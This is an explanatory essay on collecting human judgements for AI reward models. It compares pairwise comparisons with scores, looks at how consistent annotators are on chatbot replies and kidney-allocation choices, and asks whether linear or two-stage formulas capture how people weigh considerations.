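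They also checked whether the format affects which chatbot looks best. They had too few human answers for training, so they trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and another on its comparisons. Each reward model chose the best of 64 Alpaca replies to each of 553 new instructions. People then judged the chosen replies against those of an OpenAI model. The table shows how much each reward model raised the win rate over picking an Alpaca reply at random.

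| How people judged the result | Reward model trained on scores | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| By comparison | +5.3 points | +11.2 points |
| By score | +5.0 points | +4.3 points |

The reward model trained on comparisons led by almost six points when people compared replies (top row), but that lead disappeared when people scored them. The model trained on scores was then ahead by 0.7 points (bottom row), which is too small a difference to mean much. A developer who trains and tests only with comparisons could therefore overestimate the improvement.

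### Do newer studies find the same?

Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment with human judges and current models. Bansal and colleagues found that GPT-4's scores and comparisons still disagreed on 50% of pairs, compared with 54% to 58% for versions of GPT-3.5. More recent studies address parts of the question.

Ties were also common in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), where people marked 39 of 96 pairs of answers as equally good. When they preferred one answer, their choice matched the order of a language model's correctness ratings in 41 of 57 cases (72%). This is close to the two-thirds agreement in the human data from 2023, but with so few cases the true rate could be between 59% and 82%. The comparisons also came from people and the scores from a model, so some of the disagreement may be due to the different judges rather than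 the different formats.

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested language models as judges by adding a distracting feature to replies. Verdicts flipped more often when the models compared replies than when they scored them. Scoring was also more likely to produce a tie when two replies were equally good. If people behave similarly, seeing two replies together draws their attention to whatever differs, whether a missing warning sign or a more impressive layout.

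### The case for each format

Comparisons don't require judges to share a scale. Suppose the doctor would score replies A and B at 6 and 4, and a stricter colleague would score them at 4 and 2. If the colleague scores only A and the doctor scores only B, both replies get a 4, although both doctors prefer A. Either doctor would have chosen A if asked to compare the two. Scoring a poem or another complex piece of work is also hard without something to compare it with.

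Scores can show that both replies are bad, and they allow comparison between replies to different questions, which comparisons within a question can't do. Scoring five replies also takes only five judgements, while comparing every pair takes ten. Scores also indicate how far apart two replies are, though this is less reliable than the order. Mellers and colleagues found that changing the mix of gambles people saw affected the spacing of their judgements but hardly changed the order.

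Some researchers combine the formats. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, showed people two outputs together but asked for a separate score for each, citing earlier evidence that annotators agreed most under a similar arrangement. Stranges and Yang (2026), in *What Is Missing*, ask the judge to describe in writing what a reply lacks, then calculate a rating from how similar the description is to the reply. This produces fewer ties and larger gaps than numerical scores, which gives a reward model more to learn from, but a tie is correct when two replies are equally good.

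### Marking essays by comparison

Some schools have replaced marks with comparative judgement, in which teachers repeatedly say which of two essays is better and no longer have to agree on what deserves a 4 out of 6. Software then fits a Bradley–Terry model, or a similar model, to place all the essays on one scale.

Supporters often report reliability of around 0.9. Reliability usually means the share of the variation in the estimated values that does not come from estimation error. If the estimated values have a variance of 4 and the average squared error is 0.4, reliability is 0.9.

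Critics reply that software can inflate the coefficient when it chooses each new pair using the results so far. Suppose teachers judge four essays by flipping coins. In the first round, two essays win and two lose. The software then pairs the winners with each other and the losers with each other, to avoid lopsided comparisons. However the coins land, the four results always fit a ranking perfectly, because the software never compares a first-round winner with the other pair's loser, where a contradiction could appear. A fairer check is to give the same essays to two separate groups of teachers, choose each group's pairs without looking at the other's results, and see how well the final scales agree.

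Inconsistency on individual pairs doesn't necessarily ruin the overall ranking. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) asked language models to compare texts that people had already judged, including essays with human marks from 1 to 6. The models contradicted themselves mostly on pairs of similar quality. Gemma-3-4B, a small model, violated transitivity far more often than GPT-5.4-nano, but its overall ranking was not significantly further from the human one. Most of the violations came from indecision about close pairs rather than from cycles. For example, a model might be unable to separate A from B or B from C, but still prefer A to C.

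### What a reward model can claim

A reward model trained on comparisons predicts which reply people will pick when they see two together. To claim that people consider that reply better, a developer needs evidence that scores would put the two replies in the same order. Bansal and colleagues' data would support this claim for the 27% of pairs where the same reply won in both formats. When the replies tie in only one format, the developer can still favour the winner in the other, but has little basis for giving it a much higher reward. When a different reply wins in each format, the developer needs an independent reason to trust one format, as we have with the dinnerware.

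Scores and comparisons could agree and still be wrong if both shared a bias. Hosking and colleagues had one group score the overall quality of replies and another look for specific errors. Factual errors lowered the overall scores much less than refusals to answer did. People also missed more factual errors in assertive replies, judging by the researchers' own checks. If a confident tone sways the doctor's colleagues when they score a reply, it may well sway them when they compare two, and both formats would then favor the wrong reply.

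## Does the same person give the same judgement twice?

To know whether a new format has changed the doctor's answers, we need to know how often they change when the format stays the same. Psychologists use the term test–retest stability for how often a person gives the same answer to the same question on another occasion.

The Bradley–Terry model relies on some answers changing when a comparison is repeated. If the doctor finds replies A and B close and wavers between them at random, picking A 75% of the time, the model correctly puts A ahead by 1.10. But if she always prefers A when she reads carefully, and half the time picks the reply on the left without reading, her answers partly depend on where the software puts A.

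| Position of A | How often she picks A | Gap the model infers |
|---|---|---|
| Always on the left | 100% | No finite gap |
| On the left half the time | 75% | 1.10 |
| Always on the right | 50% | 0 |

Her judgement is the same in every row. The wording of a question or her mood that day can cause the same kind of error in the model.

A low rate of matching answers doesn't show which of these is happening. Someone who picks A with probability p each time gives matching answers on two occasions with probability p² + (1 − p)². When p is 75%, that is 62.5%, so even a doctor who fits the model perfectly would contradict herself on this pair more than a third of the time. Looking at which answers change, and what else changes when they do, is more informative.

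### Choosing who gets the kidney

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked members of the public which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. Each person saw 60 pairs per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for a second, and analysed only those who gave at least half of the 600 answers requested, which left 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second. In the second study, the patients differed in years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, expected working hours and obesity.

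Six pairs of patients came up in every session, with the patients swapping sides and their attributes listed in a new order. Three of the pairs were meant to have an obvious answer and three to divide people. The stability score was the share of a person's answers to a pair that went to the patient they chose more often. It can't fall below 50%, and someone who answered a pair 20 times by tossing a coin would score about 59% on average.

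In the second study, stability was at least 99% on the obvious cases and between 86% and 88% on the controversial ones. Boerstler and colleagues report that 10–18% of answers to controversial cases changed, although their tables give 10–14% for the four cases that really divided people. These rates measure how often people departed from their usual answer. Two random answers from the same person would differ more often, about one time in five on the least stable case, judging by the reported average and spread.

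Several simple explanations for the changed answers fit poorly. The second study asked people to confirm every choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time, which suggests that few of the changes were accidental. Haste doesn't explain the changes, because people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice (13.7 seconds against 9.1 in one case). The amount of information doesn't explain them either, because answers were still 99% stable in one of the obvious cases, where the patients differed on all five attributes.

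The closeness of the two patients fits the changed answers better. Boerstler and colleagues used a Bradley–Terry model to estimate how much weight each person gave each attribute, then calculated how far apart the two patients were for that person. On the controversial cases, people with a smaller gap changed their answers more often (a correlation of 0.43 between gap and stability), as we would expect if they were wavering at random. The test is slightly circular, though, because the answers to the repeated pairs also helped to set the weights.

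Boerstler and colleagues also looked for changes in how people decided. They fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session and used it to predict a choice for all 5.76 million possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person made the same prediction for 79.6% of pairs on average. Sixty answers are too few to determine exactly how someone chooses, so the models could differ even if the person hadn't changed. For comparison, the researchers simulated participants who always followed one fixed rule, and two models of the same simulated participant made the same prediction for 88.6% of pairs. They take the lower figure for real people as evidence that people's way of deciding changes from one session to the next.

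That conclusion seems too strong. The simulated participants never waver, but a real person with fixed priorities could waver on close cases, which would also make the models of their sessions agree less. A fairer simulation would include participants who waver as often as the real ones did. The models used to compare different people drew on all of each person's sessions, so they had far more data than the models of single sessions. Their agreement on 73.4% of pairs is therefore weak evidence that people resemble strangers almost as much as they resemble themselves.

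### Wavering or changing one's mind?

The time between two answers offers a better test. If the doctor wavers around a fixed judgement, answers two weeks apart should match as often as answers a day apart. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version of the kidney experiment and analysed answers from 404 members of the public who had completed at least three sessions. Participants changed their answers 6–20% of the time on average, depending on the case. When each session was modelled separately, models of the same person agreed less the further apart the sessions were. This correlation was weak (−0.12), but with so many sessions it is unlikely to be chance. So judgements drifted somewhat as well as wavering, though not much over a period of days.

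Drift can have different causes. Keswani and colleagues found that the participants with the most stable answers came to rely more and more on the attribute that mattered most to them. They may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, or they may have worked out what they cared about. The doctor might stop considering tone after 200 comparisons. A developer should then trust her earlier answers if she is tired, and her later ones if she has thought it through. Her choices look the same in both cases, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell the reason from records of choices without some explanation from the person.

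Another group, of 153 people, gave unstable answers and kept changing how much weight they gave each attribute. Bradley–Terry networks trained on each person's own answers made errors 16 percentage points more often for this group than for the most stable one. The networks may still have learned the right values, since nobody can predict random wavering. But in three of four tests, networks trained on one session of this group's answers also tended to get worse as the participants answered more questions, which constant random wavering would not cause.

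### Chatbot replies and expert readers

There is less evidence on judgements of AI outputs. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI replies to their own past questions, then compared the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same reply both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. We would expect that rate if, in every pair, they chose one reply 80% of the time and the other 20%. Switching to "about the same" also counted as a change, so people may have reversed their preference in fewer than the remaining 24 comparisons.

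People repeated 74% of the choices they had first marked "much better" and 59% of those marked "slightly better". This again suggests that people waver between close options, although with so few comparisons the difference could be chance. The researchers responded by leaving the slight preferences out of the data for their reward model. That removes noise, but it also removes the close calls that reveal the size of a difference. Boerstler and colleagues describe the same problem in kidney allocation, where the difficult cases tell us most about how someone trades one attribute against another but also get the least stable answers.

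The reward model predicted 72.8% of the clear preferences, close to the 74% that people repeated. A model could still do much better than 74%. If a person picks her favourite 85% of the time, she repeats herself only about 74% of the time, but a model that always predicts her favourite is right 85% of the time.

None of these studies tested experts' value judgements, and Boerstler and colleagues accept that doctors or kidney patients might answer differently. Two small studies of expert readers suggest that stability depends on how far explicit rules settle the answer. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), a scholar analysed the grammar of medieval Latin documents, where the same phrases came up again weeks or months later. The scholar's decisions about the same phrase matched more than 99% of the time. The scholar calls this an upper limit, because repeated phrases are the easiest to judge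 consistently.

In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label what each segment did in the story. Months later, the expert divided the myths in much the same places but labelled the segments differently in all three. The study involved only one person, so its results are only suggestive. A doctor who judges the same reply twice might likewise be very consistent about whether it mentions a stiff neck, but much less consistent about whether it is too reassuring.

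### When there is no opinion to report

A person's answers may vary because they have no judgement on the question, rather than one they waver around. Ghafouri and colleagues trace this idea, called a non-attitude, to Converse (1964), who found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related on several issues. Many people seemed to have no opinion and to answer almost at random. People do this to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and adding an "I don't know" option to a survey can dramatically change the pattern of answers.

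We can't learn how many people lack an opinion by asking everyone twice. If 60% of a group hold firm views and the other 40% answer at random, their two answers will match 80% of the time. The same would happen if everyone had a mild preference and picked their favourite about 89% of the time. Asking each person the same question many times distinguishes these two possibilities. In the second kidney study, between 15 and 23 people never changed their answer on a given controversial case, while three or four split their answers almost evenly. This looks like a mixture of firm and weak views, though someone who splits evenly may have considered the patients carefully and found them equally deserving.

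A constructed preference is a judgement that a person forms while answering. Slovic (1995) argued that people build preferences this way rather than carrying a complete ranking around with them. This would help explain why people can choose one bet but put a higher price on the other, and why "90% survival" and "10% mortality" lead to different choices. The doctor may judge every reply by how well it covers warning signs if she has just treated a case of meningitis, but look for kindness after a day of anxious patients. Each answer reflects something she values, but she may answer differently on another day.

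In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 annotators did an ordinary task comparing AI replies, and the experimenters secretly swapped each person's chosen and rejected replies four times. The annotators noticed only 9% of the swaps. Some then justified the reply they had rejected, which suggests they were making up reasons on the spot. Others gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they retained some trace of it. Missing a swap doesn't prove the choice was arbitrary, since two unfamiliar texts are easy to mix up a moment later.

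### How inconsistent are ratings used in AI research?

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these problems in two existing datasets. PRISM contains people's ratings of chatbot replies, and PluriHarms contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful various prompts are. Neither was designed for retesting, so the researchers searched for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They used software to convert each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measure how similar two lists were, with 1 meaning identical. The researchers counted a pair as inconsistent if the person's ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100.

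| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity required | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Inconsistent pairs, everyone pooled | 136 of 683 (19.9%) | 240 of 673 (35.7%) |
| Rate for the median annotator | 56.4% | 36.7% |

The PRISM figures are hard to interpret. A robustness check in the same paper, using the same threshold, gives 24,138 inconsistent pairs out of 43,933, or 54.9% instead of 19.9%. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Pairs were also matched by prompt, although people were rating replies. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical replies. In the others, one reply may have been better. In the robustness check, the inconsistency rate was 54.0% for loosely similar prompts and 54.8% for identical ones. If ratings depended mainly on the prompt, the rate should have been lower for identical prompts.

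The PluriHarms figures come from only seven pairs of prompts, and one researcher judged that the prompts in four of them differed in harmfulness. A 15-point gap between ratings in those four pairs may reflect a real difference between the prompts. For the three pairs judged equivalent, 29% of people's ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

Two of those pairs show different problems. In one, both versions asked how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems. One participant rated one version 100 and the other 0, and the average rating fell from 80 to 65 between the two. Either the wording shifted many people's ratings in the same direction, or people saw a real difference between overriding controls "ignoring alarms" and trying to "maximize reactor power output". The other pair asked how to find weaknesses in an app. Its two versions had almost the same average,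 48 and 49, but 22% of people rated them more than 30 points apart. A model trained on many people's ratings would average out these individual differences in the app ratings, but it would learn the shift in the reactor ratings.

### Sorting the contradictions

To find out why people contradicted themselves, Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases from PRISM in which one person's ratings of the same reply differed by at least 15 points. They sorted the cases into four categories.

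| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A correct answer about burying a geocache, rated 89 and 15 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact, such as not reading the reply | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's question, rated 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, rated 63 and 85 |

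These numbers don't measure how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected the cases for being inconsistent. The categories also depend largely on the researchers' own view of the content. One of their criteria was whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about it, and they classified all 18 cases of greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes. The ratings did little to distinguish the categories, since they differed by about 37 points on average for non-attitudes and 33 for constructed preferences. Someone who rated the geocaching answer 15 may have had no opinion, misread the answer, or moved the slider the wrong way. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that different causes can produce the same ratings.

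### Do inconsistent annotators change the result?

Random contradictions matter less if they cancel out. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that they don't cancel out, because the less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators gave lower harm ratings. For 18.6% of prompts, using only the more consistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on whether the prompt was harmful.

This result measures inconsistency differently, by comparing the variance of a person's ratings of all the prompts on one theme, such as privacy, with the variance of randomly chosen sets of that person's ratings. It doesn't use repeated or matched prompts. Suppose one annotator rates five privacy prompts 90 each, and another rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 because some are much more dangerous than others. If their ratings otherwise vary equally, the second annotator counts as less consistent, although she might give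 the same ratings next month. Some annotators counted as inconsistent may therefore have been better at distinguishing between prompts.

The flips came from a simulation that drew five annotators at a time for each prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators, instead of from everyone, changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The paper doesn't explain how the 18.6% follows from these counts, though the figure may combine them. Some flips are also inevitable, because removing the more lenient half of any panel will cause borderline prompts to be judged harmful, whatever made those people lenient.

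The simulation shows that the choice of annotators can change safety labels when each prompt has only five annotators, but not that the new labels are better. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody has yet established whether filtering or weighting annotators by consistency improves the resulting reward model.

### Would a better noise model be enough?

Defenders of current methods can reply that these problems call for a richer response model. For example, we could extend the Bradley–Terry formula to

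P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a − b) + s))

where r is how reliable the annotator is and s is her pull towards A when it appears on the left, with the opposite sign when it appears on the right. The answers of someone who tosses a coin would give an r of 0 and stop influencing the values. The doctor's habit of picking the left-hand reply would show up mostly in s, instead of in the gap between A and B.

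Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models exist and that training on a weak preference can be reasonable. They object that different causes need different treatment, since a developer should discard a non-attitude but rewrite a confusing question. On their measure, inconsistency varied much more between themes than between annotators, and age, education, politics and other traits explained almost none of it. A single r for each person would miss most of that variation.

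The richer model also needs repeated questions, which most collections lack. In one of the kidney cases, 52.9% of all answers favoured the same patient, although individuals gave their own usual answer 86% of the time. Most of the disagreement was therefore between people with fairly steady views. If each person had answered only once, the same split could have come from people who were each undecided. Developers need some repeated questions to tell these apart, whether they want to remove bad answers or model them.

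### Asking again

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. On a job with 10,000 answers at 50 cents each, repeating 5% adds $250 to a cost of $5,000. They suggest 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough to catch someone answering at random but not to rank careful annotators. With 20 repeats, a person who gives the same answer 80% of the time in the long run could easily score from 60% to 95%.

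A repeated comparison should show the replies in reverse order. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) did this when testing people's ratings of similarity between AI responses. Reversing the order exposes an annotator who always picks the left-hand reply, because her answer changes every time. She would look perfectly consistent if the order stayed the same.

Rewording 10–15% of the items can reveal constructed preferences, provided the meaning stays the same. "Is this response accurate and complete?" is not a valid rewording of "Is this response accurate?" because it adds a requirement. The cheapest method is to show each version to different people, but this detects only shifts in the average. It would have detected the shift in ratings for the reactor prompts but missed the changes for the app prompts, where individuals changed their ratings in both directions.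 Detecting those changes requires showing the same person both versions some time apart.

Some projects use stability to decide whose answers count. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), which concerns how robots should behave around people, had participants judge 20 of its 1,800 scenarios twice and gave more weight to those who were more stable. This reduces the influence of people who answer at random, but it could also favour annotators who ignore most of what matters. Someone who always picks the longer reply is perfectly stable, and Keswani and colleagues found that people who considered more attributes were less stable. Very high stability may even be suspicious, since Shvets found that language models repeated their readings of the myths more regularly than the human expert did. Shvets proposes using this difference to detect supposedly human annotations that came from a model.

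Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend letting people answer "unsure" or "cannot judge" without penalty. These answers differ from a tie. If the doctor says two replies are equally good, the model should give them similar values. If both replies concern a rare disease she has never treated, "cannot judge" puts no constraint on their values, while a forced choice would add a random answer to the training data.

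## Can a formula capture how a person weighs considerations?

Comparisons and scores record a person's conclusions, but not how they weighed the considerations. Long before reward models existed, psychologists tried to recover this weighing by fitting formulas to experts' past decisions, a method known as policy capturing. If it works, the formula can predict how the expert would judge cases they have never seen.

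### Fitting a formula to past decisions

The usual formula is a weighted sum of cues, the pieces of information the expert had about each case. Suppose the doctor rates, from 0 to 10, how urgently eight patients with headaches need an appointment. The only cues are whether the patient has a stiff neck and whether he has a fever.

| Symptoms | Her two ratings | Her average | The formula |
|---|---|---|---|
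| Neither | 1 and 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Fever only | 2 and 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Stiff neck only | 5 and 7 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Both | 8 and 10 | 9 | 8.5 |

Linear regression finds the weights that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. Each combination of symptoms appears equally often here, so we can do it by hand. A stiff neck raises her average rating by 4 in patients without a fever and by 6 in patients with one, so its weight is 5. A fever adds 1 without a stiff neck and 3 with one, so its weight is 2. A starting value of 1.5 then makes the average prediction equal her average rating:

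urgency = 1.5 + 5 × (stiff neck) + 2 × (fever)

In real records the cues tend to occur together, and software has to work out which of them the expert was responding to.

### A formula that beats its own expert

Goldberg (1970) studied 29 clinical psychologists who had read the personality-test results of 861 psychiatric patients and judged whether each was psychotic or neurotic. For each psychologist, he fitted a weighted sum of the test scores to their judgements. The psychologists' judgements had an average correlation of 0.28 with the patients' actual diagnoses, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect prediction. The formulas averaged 0.31, even though they were fitted only to the psychologists' judgements. Replacing an expert with such a formula is known as judgemental bootstrapping.

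The working paper *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) found the same pattern in a much larger collection of 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers, with almost 320,000 individual judgements. (The version published in 2008 covers 249 tasks.) On average, people's judgements had a correlation of 0.55 with the outcome, and formulas fitted to those judgements reached 0.64.

The doctor's ratings show how this can happen. Suppose the true urgency for the four groups turns out to be 2, 3, 6 and 9, exactly her averages. Her individual ratings correlate 0.94 with the true urgency, and the formula's correlate 0.98. Yet she knows that a fever is more alarming alongside a stiff neck, because the two together may mean meningitis, while the formula adds 2 for a fever either way. The formula is more accurate because it always gives the same rating to patients with the same symptoms,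 whereas her ratings vary by a point in either direction.

An equation that Tucker published in 1964 separates these effects:

accuracy = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

| | Meaning | The doctor | Average of 259 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | How closely the formula for the expert follows the best formula for the outcome | 1 | 0.81 |
| R_e | How well a weighted sum can predict the outcome | 0.98 | 0.79 |
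| R_s | How well a weighted sum can predict the expert | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| C | How far the expert's judgements match the outcome in what both formulas miss | 0.45 | 0.05 |

Replacing the expert with her formula makes R_s equal to 1 and removes the equation's second term, which leaves G × R_e. In the doctor's case, this loses about 0.03 of accuracy that came from knowing how the symptoms combine, but gains about 0.07 from consistency. In most of the tasks that Karelaia and Hogarth collected, even less accuracy came from such knowledge.

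The advantage was smaller for experts than for novices. The parts of people's judgements that the formulas missed were more useful in tasks with experts, where C averaged 0.17, than in tasks with novices, where it averaged 0.03. They were also more useful when people had to find the cues themselves, as a doctor does when examining a patient.

These averages warrant some caution. Karelaia and Hogarth calculated the formulas' accuracy as G × R_e, but they accept that only new cases can really test it. According to *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, earlier reviews of this kind also did not properly correct for measurement error and other flaws in the original studies.

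### Random weights do well too

A formula may predict better than the expert without containing her judgement in a purer form. Dawes (1972) gave a reason to think so in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, where he argued that formulas with random weights also beat human judges. The weights kept the right sign, so a worse symptom never led to a better prognosis, but their sizes were random. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), he compared such results. The table gives correlations with the outcome for three of them, beginning with Goldberg's psychologists.

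| What people predicted | The judges | Formulas fitted to the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades (Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Teachers' later ratings of students (Oregon) | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Equal weights did best in all three rows, even though they weren't derived from anyone's judgements. When every cue points the same way, formulas with different weights tend to rank cases similarly. For the doctor's patients, counting symptoms gives a correlation of 0.90 with the true urgency. So the fact that a formula beats the expert is hardly any evidence that it uses her weights.

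Hoffman (1960) had already called these formulas "paramorphic", borrowing a word from mineralogy. Two minerals can have the same chemical composition but different crystal structures. Similarly, a formula can reproduce an expert's answers without describing how she reaches them.

This doesn't matter much if the aim is to predict a diagnosis, because we can check both the doctor and the formula against the confirmed diagnosis and use whichever predicts better. But when the doctor makes a value judgement, such as giving one patient priority over another, no later test will show who deserved it. If the formula disagrees with her, we can't tell whether it has corrected a mistake or left out a consideration she would insist on.

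### Who should get the kidney?

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) fitted a formula to moral choices of this kind in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*. In a kidney exchange, patients who have a willing but incompatible donor swap donors. Software looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, and several sets may tie.

The researchers first asked 100 people which facts about patients should affect who gets a kidney. They gave each of the three most popular answers two possible values: age (30 or 70), drinking before diagnosis (one drink a month or five a day), and other health problems (none, or skin cancer in remission). Combining these values gives eight possible patients and 28 pairs. Each of 289 people recruited online judged all 28 pairs, and the researchers used the pooled answers to estimate a Bradley–Terry strength for each patient.

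| Patient | Strength at age 30 | Strength at age 70 | Difference in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely drinks, healthy | 1.000 | 0.070 | 2.7 |
| Rarely drinks, cancer in remission | 0.236 | 0.024 | 2.3 |
| Drinks heavily, healthy | 0.103 | 0.011 | 2.2 |
| Drinks heavily, cancer in remission | 0.036 | 0.003 | 2.6 |

If a weighted sum described the group perfectly, the four numbers in the last column would be equal. They are fairly close, so a weighted sum is a decent summary of the pooled answers.

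Freedman and colleagues point out that strengths of 1.000 and 0.236 don't mean that saving the first patient is more than four times as important as saving the second. They used the strengths only to break ties between equally large sets of swaps. They never let the software give up a transplant for the sake of a preferred patient, because they hadn't asked anyone whether, say, two young patients should come before three old ones. In simulations of five years of matching, breaking ties this way found a kidney for the most preferred type of patient nearly twice as often as for the least preferred. The results hardly changed when the researchers kept the order but made the strengths almost equal, from 1 down to 0.993, so the order was enough for breaking ties.

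The survey could not show how people weigh age, however. Someone who cares about every year of a patient's age and someone who cares only whether the patient is under 65 would both favour the 30-year-old over the 70-year-old. They might disagree about whether to favour a 40-year-old over a 60-year-old, but no question included patients of those ages. The researchers accept that a real exchange would need more than two ages.

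### How people explain their choices

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about how they make moral decisions. Participants imagined sitting on a hospital committee, chose one patient from each of three pairs, and explained their choices aloud. Two of the pairs came from the earlier study by Boerstler and colleagues, in which people often changed their answers.

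Ten of the 20 used thresholds or otherwise treated an attribute in a way that a straight line can't describe. The table shows some of the rules and what a weighted sum assumes instead.

| Rule that some participants described | What a weighted sum assumes |
|---|---|
| Having any dependents matters, but not how many | Each further dependent adds the same amount |
| Time on the waiting list matters once it reaches about five years | Every year adds the same amount |
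| Dependents matter only if they are young | The weight of one attribute never depends on another |
| A small difference can be ignored | Every difference counts for something |
| The most important attribute decides, unless the patients are close on it | Several small advantages can outweigh a large one |

Participants had reasons for these rules. The interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live for 5 to 10 years on average, so some took waiting time seriously from the fifth year. One participant considered whether a patient had dependents but not how many, reasoning that losing a parent is an enormous loss whether one child suffers it or two.

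Four participants, however, gave each patient points for favourable attributes, which is close to a weighted sum. When the interviewers described five ways of deciding, many participants chose the one with weights as the best match for their own. They could say which attributes mattered more but could not give exact weights.

Six participants expressed doubt about their decisions, and some said that more information about the patients might change their minds. Four changed an opinion during the interview. One first said that a patient's working hours shouldn't matter, then began to count them as a sign of how well the patient would live after the transplant.

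However, people's explanations don't reliably show how they decided. In the experiment described earlier, some annotators gave reasons for preferring a reply they had actually rejected. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that people may have been influenced by things they didn't mention, and that some confused their own way of deciding with the policy they would recommend. Each participant made only three choices, so the researchers also couldn't check whether people followed their stated rules. These studies didn't examine experts, and a transplant surgeon might have firmer rules or more exceptions.

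### A model with room for rules

Several of the same researchers then built a model that can represent many of these rules. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) divides a decision into two stages. The person first edits each attribute, for example by treating the number of dependents as just "some" or "none". She then combines the edited attributes to compare the patients, for instance with the Bradley–Terry formula.

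The model follows from a few conditions on choice. Swapping the patients' positions must not affect which one is chosen, and the chance of choosing A over C must follow from the chances for A over B and for B over C. Together with a technical condition, these imply that the chance of choosing one patient over another depends only on the difference between their hidden values. If the attributes also act independently, each patient's value is a sum of contributions, one from each attribute, and each contribution can follow a curve of any shape. The ordinary weighted sum is the special case in which all the curves are straight lines. A more flexible version lets one attribute change how the others count.

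The researchers fitted a separate model to each of 55 people from the study by Boerstler and colleagues, and to five simulated judges programmed with rules from the interviews. They trained on 70% of each person's choices and predicted the rest.

| Model | First kidney study | Second kidney study | Simulated judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (logistic regression) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Two stages | 90% | 90% | 89% |
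| Decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions) | 83% | 79% | 82% |

For real people, the two-stage model gained at most one percentage point in accuracy, but it could still describe them very differently from the weighted sum. For one participant, it was right 78% of the time and the weighted sum 76%, a gap smaller than the usual variation between repeated tests. In both models, dependents and drinking mattered most and past crimes hardly at all. The two-stage model differed in giving the first dependent much more weight than the second, and in counting the years of life a patient would gain only if he had no dependents. We don't know whether the participant would recognise this description, since Cousins and colleagues leave studies with users to later work.

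There is no such doubt about the simulated judges, because the researchers wrote their rules. One judge gave a point to the patient who would gain more years of life, a point to any patient with dependents and a point to anyone who had waited more than six years. Random noise then altered the result, so a patient who was one point ahead won 84% of the time. The two-stage model found both thresholds and predicted 76% of the choices, while the weighted sum, which has no thresholds, predicted 74%. A developer who saw only these percentages would have little reason to think that one model had the rule roughly right and the other did not.

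The two-stage model is limited too, because it assumes that people don't choose in cycles and aren't swayed by the order of the options. Cousins and colleagues ask whether the model would align an AI system with how people actually decide or with an idealised version of it.

### When two rules give the same answers

Different rules can explain the same comparisons, just as different reward functions could explain the same behaviour in the ambulance driver example. Suppose the doctor judges replies to patients on safety and kindness, each from 0 to 10. Rule 1 doubles the safety mark, adds the kindness mark and picks the reply with the higher total. Rule 2 does the same unless only one reply has a safety mark below 3, in which case it rejects that reply.

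A developer holds back 1,000 comparisons for testing. Most of the replies are reasonably safe, so only 40 pairs contain exactly one reply below the limit, and in 30 of those the unsafe reply would lose under Rule 1 anyway. The two rules therefore agree on 990 pairs. If the doctor follows Rule 2 but slips at random one time in ten, Rule 2 will predict about 90.0% of her answers and Rule 1 about 89.2%. Such figures vary by chance by about a percentage point from one set of 1,000 comparisons to the next, so the test gives almost no evidence about which rule she follows.

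The difference matters once the developer trains a chatbot on the result. Under Rule 1, a reply with 2 for safety and 10 for kindness scores 14, and one with 5 for safety and 3 for kindness scores 13. The doctor would reject the first reply nine times out of ten. Training could still make such replies common, and the developer could not have foreseen this from the 89% accuracy.

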